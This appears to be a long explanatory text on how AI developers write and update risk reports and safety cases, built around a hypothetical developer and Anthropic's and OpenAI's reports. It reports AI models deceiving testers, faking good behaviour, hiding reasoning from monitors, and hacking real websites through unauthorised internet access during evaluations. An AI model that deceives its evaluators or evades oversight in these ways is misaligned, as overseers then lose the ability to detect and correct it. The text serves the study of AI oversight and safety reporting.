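A developer can describe every test carefully and still leave readers unsure whether the model is safe to release. Some reports are compilations, in which the developer lists tests and scores and lets readers draw their own conclusions. In an argument-based report, the developer starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model adds very little risk of a biological attack", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Many reports mix the two.

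### Where safety cases come from

Argument-based reports are modelled on safety cases, which have a history outside AI, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers developed them for industries where one accident can kill many people. In Britain, nuclear operators have to write safety cases, railway companies had to from 1994, and the Ministry of Defence came to require them for military aircraft. The operator has to persuade the regulator that the system is safe, so the regulator doesn't need a detailed rule for every component. This approach is attractive for AI because nobody yet knows what the detailed rules should be.

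*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives, argument, evidence and scope. Suppose a rail company wants to run a new train. The scope is that train on a particular line, and the objective is that it can always stop before a red signal. The evidence is 200 test stops, all short enough. But if the company ran the tests on dry track, an inspector can't tell from them what would happen on wet rails covered in leaves. In its argument, the company explains why the tests still count in those conditions, or what else it has done to prepare for them.

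### One set of results, written both ways

Suppose Larch has learned from its mistake with refusals. It trains a smaller model, tests it with refusals switched off, and publishes three results.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions on handling dangerous pathogens | 45% | Stronger safeguards are triggered at 60% |
| 50 faulty laboratory procedures to correct | 32% | Experts average 40% |
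| Planning exercise for 24 beginners | 3 of 12 succeeded with the model | 2 of 12 succeeded with an internet search |

All three results look reassuring, and most readers would probably conclude that Larch can release the model. Here is the same evidence as an argument:

- Main claim: releasing the model with ordinary safeguards would barely increase the chance that a beginner makes a biological weapon.
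  - Claim 1: a beginner would mainly need help with knowledge, laboratory faults and planning, which the three tests cover. Evidence: a threat model that Larch wrote with outside biologists.
  - Claim 2: the model gives too little help with any of these. Evidence: the three results.
  - Claim 3: the scores are close to the best anyone could get from the model. Evidence: two days of trying different prompts.
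  - Claim 4: new tools and techniques won't change this much after release. Evidence: none.

Anyone reassured by the table had assumed claim 3, perhaps without noticing. Two days of prompting is weak support for that claim. In the invented example from the STREAM paper, more generous test conditions raised a model's score by 17 points. The same gain would take Larch's model to 62%, above the trigger. Claim 4 has no support.

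Claim 2 also looks weaker once Larch has to rely on the beginners' study. Suppose the model doubles a beginner's chance of success, from one in six to one in three. There would still be about a 39% chance that three or fewer of the 12 people using it succeed, so Larch could easily get this result from a model that helps a good deal.

A compilation that followed STREAM would also disclose how Larch elicited the model's abilities, so a careful reader could spot the problem there too. The advantage of an argument is that Larch has to state that two days was enough, and critics can hold it to that. But the format can't make Larch support the claim, and if Larch just writes that it "considers its elicitation adequate", readers are hardly better off than with the table.

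### Templates from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has worked on what such arguments might look like for AI, mostly using hypothetical models. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the institute and GovAI, is for a developer that wants to argue its model can't do dangerous hacking. The developer identifies the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses tasks to represent them, explains the test conditions, and connects the results to the main claim.

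That kind of argument stops working once a model has the dangerous ability. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues consider how a company could argue that its safeguards would stop a model it uses from stealing its data, if the model might try to. The company would have to show that its testers had brought out the model's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards would work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and that it had extrapolated cautiously from the test results. The first requirement is the same as Larch's claim 3.

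Researchers at the institute have also sketched an argument that a model is honest because of how its developer trained it. They list research problems that still need to be solved before the argument is convincing. A sketch like this can help researchers decide what to study, but a developer couldn't yet use it to justify a release.

### Anthropic's numbered claims

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a real model in October 2025. Bowman and colleagues knew of no complete argument of this kind from another frontier developer. Anthropic's policy at the time required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model passed a certain capability threshold. No model had passed that threshold, so Anthropic produced the pilot report as practice.

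Anthropic called its pilot document a "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that it had shown the risk to be below a level set in advance. The report only estimates how large the risk was, and concludes that it was very low but not completely negligible. A company can publish an honest risk report even when the risk is too high, whereas a successful safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough.

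The Anthropic (2025) pilot makes three claims about Claude Opus 4, then the company's most capable model:

- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

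After each claim, Anthropic considers whether the model could have produced the evidence by deceiving its testers. It then goes through nine routes to catastrophe and states how much reassurance comes from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, and the company's ability to detect and respond to bad behaviour. For example, the evidence is more reassuring about plans that need long, reliable and secret work than about harm from a single action.

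Anthropic also disclosed in the pilot that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation on any of the three tests it ran related to the claim about hiding. Better prompts might have noticeably improved the scores. This weakens Anthropic's argument less than it would weaken Larch's, because Anthropic also relied on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's frequent mistakes in long tasks.

Writing the argument seems to have helped in practice. Bowman and colleagues report that drafting the pilot and working with its reviewers led them to substantially revise their threat models. The work also supported changes in how Anthropic trained its models, meant to make their written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

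Anthropic has kept changing the structure of its reports since then. Its February 2026 report made four claims about Claude Opus 4.6, including that the model couldn't undermine the company's alignment assessment. In April, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, grouped much of its material by type of evidence. The August report returned to numbered claims and made eight, several with sub-claims.

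The August argument divides the risk by the kind of misalignment that might cause it. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic already has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in circumstances that testing might miss. For each kind, the expected harm depends on how likely the misalignment is, how much damage it would do, and how much of that damage the safeguards would fail to prevent.

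The table paraphrases Anthropic's eight claims alongside the responses that Mowshowitz gave in his review.

| Anthropic's claim | Mowshowitz's response |
|---|---|
| 1. Models probably can't do much to undermine oversight without being noticed | Probably true for now, though he is sceptical of the evidence, which comes from tests |
| 2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low | Reasonable if only catastrophic harm counts |
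| 3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely | Agrees, but has doubts about the supporting arguments |
| 4. The expected harm from severe, context-dependent misalignment that nobody knows about is low | Probably true, but the arguments are weak and rest mostly on experience |
| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Sceptical of several steps |
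| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Disagrees, because a company is unlikely to have dealt with something it hasn't detected |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Disagrees |
| 8. The risk from misalignment that someone creates deliberately is low | This claim alone rules out an overall rating below "low" |

Mowshowitz more or less accepts the first four claims and rejects two of the others. It would have been hard for him to respond this specifically to a list of scores. The claim-by-claim structure also helps reviewers with limited access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument using only the internal version of the report.

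### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes applying the idea earlier, during training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Ideally, this documentation would be as strong as a safety case.

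OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. An engineer who has studied one valve can predict much about others of the same design, but a developer can't assume that its next model will behave like the last one.

The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it during training, and monitors it. According to Bu Shuqing's Chinese-language news summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI also wants someone outside the training team to write a dissenting report. That person looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

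If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company is supposed to activate a plan for pausing every affected run. This makes the document more useful than an ordinary report, because the company has decided in advance what to do if its premises fail. OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice, so it is too early to know whether a dissenting report will ever stop a training run.

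These cases may be of little use to public readers. The guidelines provide for access by internal oversight bodies and auditors. They also call for public disclosure of the findings from investigations into severe misalignment incidents, but those findings would come out only after an incident had occurred.

### Confirmation bias and convenient evidence

People who set out to show that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the key dangers. It also found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became paperwork to support that assumption.

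AI developers are at least as exposed to this, because they usually want to release the model. OpenAI's dissenting report is a sensible response, as were the reviews of Anthropic's pilot by an internal team and by METR. Both reviewers endorsed the pilot's assessment of the risk but questioned some of its reasoning and evidence. However, an internal dissenter still works for the company, and a company can publish criticism without acting on it. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic essentially concedes his objections in several places in its August report and then keeps the same conclusions.

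Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the expectation that it would notice if a model misbehaved. Mowshowitz's best example against this is an evaluation that Anthropic ran. He says that models in it had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites, and that the company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. This should make readers less confident that Anthropic would catch a model with dangerous goals, though it doesn't show that Anthropic would miss one.

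A developer may also choose evidence because it fits the claim. If Larch ran six biology tests and three looked bad, it could base its argument on the other three. Evidence can also be real but too weak to support the claim that rests on it, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found with a survey in Anthropic's February report.

Compilations don't solve this problem, because a developer can leave unwelcome tests out of a table just as easily. A better remedy is to require the developer to list every relevant test it ran, whether or not the argument uses it. It also helps if the developer states in advance which results would change its conclusion, as STREAM encourages.

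### False precision

An argument divided into numbered claims can look more exact than it is. Anthropic's claim 3 has four sub-claims. Past models and the alignment assessment each suggest that severe, pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments in deliberately training misaligned models and an examination of the training process each suggest that it is only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic combines the four into "very unlikely".

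That is a fair inference if the four kinds of evidence are largely independent. Suppose each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. If they fail independently, all four would miss it 0.8% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance that the model can fool all four at once, the figure rises to nearly 6%.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts in its August report that many of the other claims would fail if claim 1 were false and models could act against oversight unnoticed. Because several of the eight claims depend on the same assumption, a reader might overestimate how much independent support the conclusion has.

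Developers can reduce false precision by leaving out numbers they can't justify. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic said it didn't understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability. But the words used instead, such as "low" and "very low", are vague. Two people can agree that a risk is "very low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000. If the developer has some basis for a rough range, giving that range and the reasons it might be wrong would be more useful than a single number or an adjective.

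### Evidence before claims

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks people are asking for verified arguments too soon. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra points out that the science of losing control of AI is very young. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to do well on such tests.

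She thinks companies' current claims are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. The field therefore needs much more concrete evidence about the risk and how companies are managing it. She wants companies to publish far more, and outside investigators to form hypotheses and look for creative ways to test them. This approach is closer to ordinary science than to checking a safety case line by line.

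She also wants both groups to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of the difficult scientific judgements. Cotra expects three benefits:

- Competitors could copy safety methods that work. Social and legal obstacles make it hard for them to share details privately, so they learn mostly from public documents, and today's system cards and risk reports often lack the necessary detail.
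- Scientists outside the companies could help set standards. They have less to gain from moving quickly and would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
- Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

No one can do this completely. Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. METR published a methodology appendix but not its prompts or code.

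Cotra's criticism applies to some claims much more than others. The pilot's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work is fairly concrete, and an outsider with access to the model could have tested it. The August claim that "threat modeling is sufficient" is much harder to test, because nobody can list the threats Anthropic failed to think of. A developer could help by marking which of its claims an outsider could test, and how.

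Arguments also help researchers decide what evidence to collect. Larch had three results and might have paid for a fourth quiz. Writing out claim 3 shows that the money would be better spent on a serious attempt to raise the existing scores. If Larch publishes thousands of transcripts without explaining which ones matter, only a few specialists will have time to look, and most readers will learn very little.

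Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, has a more basic objection. The paper criticises a proposal that would require a company to halt development until auditors found its safety argument convincing. According to Westover, nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let progress continue. Companies might then carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

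This is a strong objection to treating a safety case as a permit, and OpenAI's own admission about rigour lends it some support, but it is a much weaker objection to publishing the argument. Westover accepts that risk assessment is important and wants a proper science of it. Outsiders can more easily identify flaws in a company's reasoning when they can read it. The danger is greatest when a company or regulator assumes that an argument is good simply because it exists.

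### Whether a report can do both

Anthropic's 2025 pilot is the best evidence that one document can contain both an argument and much of its supporting material. The main text sets out the claims, and the appendices include detailed evaluation results, the instructions given to an automated auditor, and the prompts for programs that searched the model's reasoning for signs of deception. Anthropic redacted some text, but METR saw the full text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate.

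A report that contains both the argument and the full results would be very long. Anthropic's August report is already very long, even though much of the underlying test data is in separate system cards. Splitting the material is reasonable if the report cites the exact result that supports each claim. Otherwise readers have to search several hundred pages for the evidence the developer had in mind.

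Readers should also be able to use the results without relying on the argument. If the people writing the argument choose which tests to publish, the evidence will tend to favour their conclusion, however many appendices they add. Larch could avoid this by publishing all its biology results in a standard format such as STREAM, then writing a one- or two-page argument that refers to them. Critics could then use the results even if they rejected the argument, and if they found a result missing, they could say which claim it affected.

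How confidently a developer should argue that risk is acceptable depends on the subject. A developer with good tests of a weak model may be able to argue fairly convincingly that the model can't help a beginner make a weapon. For misalignment in highly capable models, a developer may only be able to offer an estimate that rests on several unsupported premises. Larch should publish claim 4 and say that it has no evidence for it, so that outside researchers know what to test next.

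## When should a report appear, and how should it be updated?

Larch's fourth claim was that new tools and techniques wouldn't change its results much after release. Even a well-supported claim like this becomes less reliable over time, because the developer may train the model further, connect it to more software or discover a weakness in a safeguard. Some proposals require a report when a model is publicly released, some when the company starts using it internally, and some on a fixed schedule.

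### Release, internal use or a fixed date

Most reports accompany a release, and Anthropic's proposed law and SB 53 both require one at that point. This timing suits the risk from outside users, who mostly can't misuse a model before they have access to it. The requirement is also easy to enforce, since anyone can see when a model is released and check whether it came with a system card.

A rule that requires a report only when a model is released doesn't cover what happens before then. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. During internal use, a model may have access to training code and security systems, and staff may run versions that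 don't refuse requests.

Some models are never released to the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model that appears more powerful than the company's best public one. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. If Anthropic published reports only for released models, outsiders would have none for Model 2.

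METR argued in January 2025 for testing before widespread internal use, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) likewise advises OpenAI to evaluate risks before broad internal use. A report due at that point addresses sabotage, theft and misuse by staff while the company can still restrict access. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that internal systems change continuously, so there may be no natural moment to report. Outsiders also can't see when internal use begins, so they can't tell whether a report is late. And a report written that early can contain little about how millions of people outside the company will use the model.

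If reports are published on a fixed schedule, nobody has to decide whether an event is important enough to report. Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular standalone report to a section in a system card, because a company may use models for research or testing that isn't tied to a particular release. Regular reports also cover small changes that add up to a large one. But something important can happen the day after a report comes out and go unreported until the next one.

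### Anthropic's calendar and the missing month

The most detailed calendar rule is the three-to-six-month one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which also allows up to 30 days between a report's coverage date and its publication. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, required a report to cover all public models "at the time of its publication". Anthropic added the 30-day allowance in July so that staff wouldn't have to incorporate very recent developments at short notice.

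Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start only at that determination, so the public may wait longer if Anthropic is slow to recognise the risk.

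Three disclosures came between the second report's coverage date, 15 July 2026, and its publication on 14 August. OpenAI disclosed a failure in its own testing on 21 July, and Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days later, according to Casar. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed what Mythos 5 had done on the live internet.

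The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April, well within the period the report covers, but the company didn't find it until after that period had ended. Anthropic did consider recent disclosures when it raised its misalignment rating. Under its policy, a report may include information from after the period, but that information need not be complete. So a reader can't tell from the coverage date alone what the company knew when it finished writing. A second date, for the last day on which anyone added new evidence, would be an easy fix.

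Mowshowitz thinks a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Some reports have taken longer. METR, for example, published its assessment of four companies on 19 May 2026, nine weeks after the assessment window closed on 16 March.

The interval between reports matters more than the lag before publication. If a safeguard fails the day after a coverage date, the company can leave the failure out of the report it publishes up to 30 days later, and the next report isn't due for another six months. The public could wait almost seven months to learn of it, or almost four if the company reports every three months.

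### Assessing a company instead of a model

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. METR's pilot examined the most capable internal models at four companies, along with non-public information about how staff used them. METR says this breadth and access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

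Much of the evidence about misalignment concerns the company, including how much work staff hand over to AI agents, what the agents have permission to change, and whether anyone would notice if they misbehaved. For the pilot, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors its agents. The results are relevant to every model the software monitors, so repeating the exercise for each release would waste effort.

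The case for company-wide reports is weaker for biological misuse, and METR doesn't claim otherwise. A new model may change what the public can get from AI on the day it is released, and a company-wide report three months later would be too late. A company-wide assessment is better as an addition to system cards than as a replacement.

### A common standard for internal use

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all address developers' internal use of models in some way, but let them decide most of what to report. Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, so that one format would serve all three. It covers two dangers: a model that does harm on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. For each, the developer gives evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

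| Danger | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model misbehaves | Scores on AI research and software tests; how much of the company's research it does; whether it can hide its reasoning | Tests that offer an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave; cheating on tasks; incidents in real use | What staff use it for; its permissions; how well monitoring holds up under attack |
| An insider misuses a model | How much more it helps than public models do; whether users can get around its refusals | Staff vetting; records of security violations | Who has access; logging; defences against manipulation of staff |

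Arguments that a model lacks the means to do harm are likely to go out of date first, because models keep improving. Delaney and colleagues think arguments that it lacks the opportunity are strongest when the company regularly attacks its own controls. They expect motive to matter most in the long run, since a very capable model in wide use will have the means and the opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

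The report should also include the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion and explain any missing evidence. Full test methods go in a technical annex. The section on insiders goes to regulators in confidence, because describing staff vetting and access controls would help someone evade them.

To decide when to report, a developer asks whether an internal system poses more risk than anything it has released. The system could pose more risk because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If it does pose more risk, and the developer has no safety case or the existing one no longer holds, the developer has 14 days to supply a new or revised one. Otherwise it reports every three months, in line with the schedule the two state laws suggest.

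The 14 days appear to start after internal use begins, which is less cautious than the Future of Life Institute's advice to OpenAI. The standard for acceptable risk is also fairly lenient, because a developer needs to argue only that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI. If public models became dangerous, an equally dangerous internal model could pass. Anthropic's policy avoids this by requiring an estimate of absolute risk.

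Charnock and colleagues would cover any model that does sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use the same model. They want a report after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They would also have developers report new sensitive uses that the old safety case already covers. For a company unwilling to answer their full list, they suggest starting with four questions:

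- Which worrying behaviours does it monitor for, and how would it respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

### Changes that should reopen a report

The table compares Delaney and colleagues' rules for internal use with Anthropic's. Anthropic can publish sooner than its policy requires, as it did with the July incidents.

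| Change | Delaney and colleagues | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Further training makes the model much more capable | Update within 14 days | Separate analysis at release, or within 30 days for a much riskier internal model |
| New tools | A single tool can wait for the quarterly report; several together may require an update | Next risk report |
| Wider access or permissions | Update within 14 days if harm becomes easier | Next risk report |
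| Weakened safeguards | Update within 14 days if the safety case no longer holds | Next risk report |
| Serious, unforeseen incident | New safety case within 14 days | Next risk report |
| An assumption fails | Full or targeted update within 14 days, depending on the damage | Next risk report |

Anthropic's policy sets a deadline for reporting a more capable model but not for reporting a broken safeguard. This seems backwards, because a safeguard can fail overnight, while a new model takes months to train. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers on contractors' conversations ended in April 2026, but the public didn't learn about it until August. A 14-day deadline for reporting broken safeguards would probably have made the gap public in the spring. That deadline isn't extreme, since SB 53 allows 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident to the state.

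Whatever the deadline, the developer usually decides whether its own safety case has failed, and it has an incentive to decide that it hasn't. The EU Code's list of conditions that would undermine a conclusion partly remedies this, because outsiders who can read the list can see when one of those conditions has occurred and the time limit for an update has started.

After each small change, Larch should compare its system with the version it last assessed in full, rather than with the previous day's version. Ten minor tools might each look harmless when added one day at a time, but together they could let a model do something nobody tested.

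### One model under three rules

Suppose Larch trains a new model that is much more capable than anything it has released. Larch published its last periodic risk report on 1 December. It recognises any increase in risk immediately, but takes all the time Anthropic's policy would allow to meet each deadline. Some of its researchers keep using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, so Delaney and colleagues' rules continue to apply after release.

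| Date | What happens | Release rule | Delaney and colleagues | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Staff start using the model | Nothing | Full report by 24 January | Separate analysis by 9 February |
| 20 February | The model gets permission to edit training code | Nothing | Targeted update by 6 March | Nothing yet |
| 15 April | Larch releases the model | System card | Nothing new | Analysis of biological risk, if February's left it out |
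| 10 May | A user publishes a way around the refusals | Nothing | Nothing, because the rules cover internal use | Nothing yet |
| 1 June | No change | Nothing | Quarterly report by 6 June | Risk report with a coverage date of 2 May |
| 1 July | Staff start using a much more capable upgrade | Nothing | Full report by 15 July | Separate analysis by 31 July |
| 1 August | Larch releases the upgrade | New system card | Nothing new | Analysis of biological risk, if July's left it out |

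Under the release rule, the public is told nothing for the first 95 days, including the eight weeks when the model can edit training code. Documents come earliest under Delaney and colleagues' rules, but they go to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

None of the three rules requires Larch to respond promptly to the 10 May event, even though that event may remove the main reason for thinking the release was safe. The event falls just after the June report's coverage date, so Larch could wait until 1 December to discuss it. A combined system would need an update rule for public models as well as internal ones.

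### Do early deadlines produce thin reports?

Following all three rules would mean at least nine documents in about seven months, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this would be a problem. Its first safety framework required comprehensive assessments every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. Charnock and colleagues also worry that frequent triggers would encourage companies to rush their reports or fill them in improperly.

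Some evidence also takes time to arrive. In its review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident.

These are good reasons not to demand a full report every quarter, but they don't rule out a short early one. Delaney and colleagues want the depth of a report to match the increase in risk since the last one. A developer could reuse recent results from expensive tests, such as uplift studies. If a system has barely changed, its quarterly report could mostly reaffirm the previous one. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from setting up the process, though they didn't estimate it.

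Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before using the model widely inside the company. A study with human participants takes longer than a day, but testers can look for obvious misbehaviour in that time. Larch could do the same, then publish two pages listing what it had tested, what it hadn't, and when the full results were due. Until then it could limit the model to 20 researchers and keep it away from training code, since a thin report is dangerous mainly when a company treats it as permission for everything a thorough report might have justified.

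Developers could still copy the same paragraph into each quarterly report to say that nothing has changed. To make that harder, they should list what they rechecked and give the date of each result they reused.

### Versions, and the report METR reviewed twice

When a developer updates a report, readers need to know which version they are reading. Each version should have a number and a date, identify the exact model tested, and list what changed and why. Earlier versions should stay online.

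Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 does some of this well, with four dated sets of changes recorded between 6 February and 6 March 2026. For example, the model's score on one difficult exam fell from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved detector found three more cases of cheating. Anthropic also changed a promise to write sabotage reports on "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 so that it covers "all future frontier models", explaining that the new wording matched its original commitment. The extra word narrows the promise, and few readers would have noticed it without the list of changes.

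Corrections can also affect how readers interpret a test. Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in the Opus 4.8 system card six days after publication (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes). A low score is more reassuring when the model had no token limit, because running out of tokens can't explain the result.

A product name alone doesn't identify the version of a model that was tested. Anthropic generally tested the final version of Opus 4.6, but many dangerous capability results came from whichever version from training had scored highest. This is cautious, but anyone trying to repeat a test needs to know which version produced each score.

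Reasons for changes are useful too. On 5 May 2026 Anthropic moved the target date for a security research project on its safety roadmap from 15 May to 30 September, and explained that it was prioritizing other security work. Readers can judge that decision because they can see both dates and the reason.

The problem is harder when an outside reviewer is involved. Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly after releasing the model. METR reviewed the 11 February version and a later one that Anthropic shared on 3 March, and wrote a separate document about each. It recommended that readers use its review of the February version (2026), because that was the version it first received. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the March version. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version "in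 content, though not necessarily in exact wording".

For a time, then, one of the two reviews assessed a text that the public couldn't read. Suppose METR had criticised an argument in February and Anthropic had fixed it in March. Someone who read the February review with the updated report would think METR had rejected the fixed argument, while someone who read the March review with the original report would think METR had accepted the faulty one.

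METR guarded against this by dating both texts, describing the differences in an appendix, and promising another review if the eventual public changes materially affected its opinions. But Anthropic's system card gives the report's publication date as 10 February, while METR refers to a version of 11 February. These may well be the same text, but a version number on the cover would have shown whether they are.

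The same thing happened in May, when METR (2026) published two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. One covered the original section and the other covered changes Anthropic hadn't yet published. The section's conclusion applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but by May Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for ten weeks. A developer that advertises an outside review should therefore state which version of the report the reviewer read and which models it covered.

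## How can completeness be scored?

A reader with the right version of a report can compare it with a standard and count what is missing. Turning that count into a score involves several choices, so two graders can give the same report very different marks without either making a mistake.

### The choices in a rubric

A grader must first choose whether to score a single test, a report or a whole company. Suppose Larch describes three tests in its report, and a grader gives the descriptions 90%, 50% and 10%. The average is 50%, and Larch could advertise the 90%, but if the decision to release the model relied on all three tests, the 10% probably matters most. Company scores usually also draw on policies, blog posts and help pages, so a company can score well even if its main report is thin.

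The criteria should leave little room for argument. The indicators in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) were meant to be "concrete, specific, and decidable", such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. The question "Was the testing adequate?" would not meet that standard, since two experts could read the same report and disagree.

Yes-or-no marks are the easiest to apply, but they give a nearly complete answer the same zero as a blank one. Partial marks, such as STREAM's half points, distinguish the two but require more judgement.

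The grader also decides how much each item counts, and what to do with items that don't apply. The usual formula is a weighted average:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here *s* is the mark for an item, from 0 to 1, and *w* is that item's weight. Suppose a grader uses five items to assess what Larch wrote about its biology test.

| Item | Mark | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
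|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model tested | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number and format of the questions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison with human experts | 0.5: gives their score but not how many took part | 1 | 3 |
| Effect of refusals on the score | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Qualifications of the people who marked the answers | Not applicable: a computer marked them | – | – |

The same report gets a different score under each of three scoring rules. If the grader drops the last item and weights the rest equally, Larch gets 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. If the last item counts as zero, Larch gets 2.5 out of 5, or 50%, and loses marks for not describing people it never used. With the unequal weights and the last item dropped, Larch gets 3.5 out of 8, or 43.75%.

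Dropping items is the fairest of these rules, but it gives developers a reason to claim that awkward items don't apply to them. The grader should therefore decide which items to drop and publish the list.

An average also lets easy items make up for hard ones. If the standard had ten more items like the model's release date, and Larch supplied them all, its score would rise from 62.5% to 89% even though it still included nothing about refusals. One remedy is to make some items essential, so that a report missing any of them fails whatever its average. If the effect of refusals were essential, Larch would fail whether it scored 43.75%, 62.5% or 89%. This rule gives a report with one serious gap the same verdict as an empty report, so it makes sense to publish the percentage next to the pass or fail.

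The formula doesn't specify who awards the marks or whether the developer can challenge them before publication. A right of reply lets a developer point out a page that the grader missed, but it also favors companies with enough staff to dispute their marks.

### Five instruments in use

Existing scoring tools make these choices differently. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores what companies disclose, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers their safety practices more broadly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades policies. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) introduces software that scores public documentation. Evaluation Cards (Ghosh et al., June 2026) include a completeness score for the documentation of individual benchmarks.

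| Instrument | Unit | Items | Marks | Weights | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Company, mainly its flagship model | 100 | Yes or no | Equal | Two researchers for each item |
| AI Safety Index | Company | 37, in six domains | A letter grade for each domain | Each reviewer's own | Seven outside experts |
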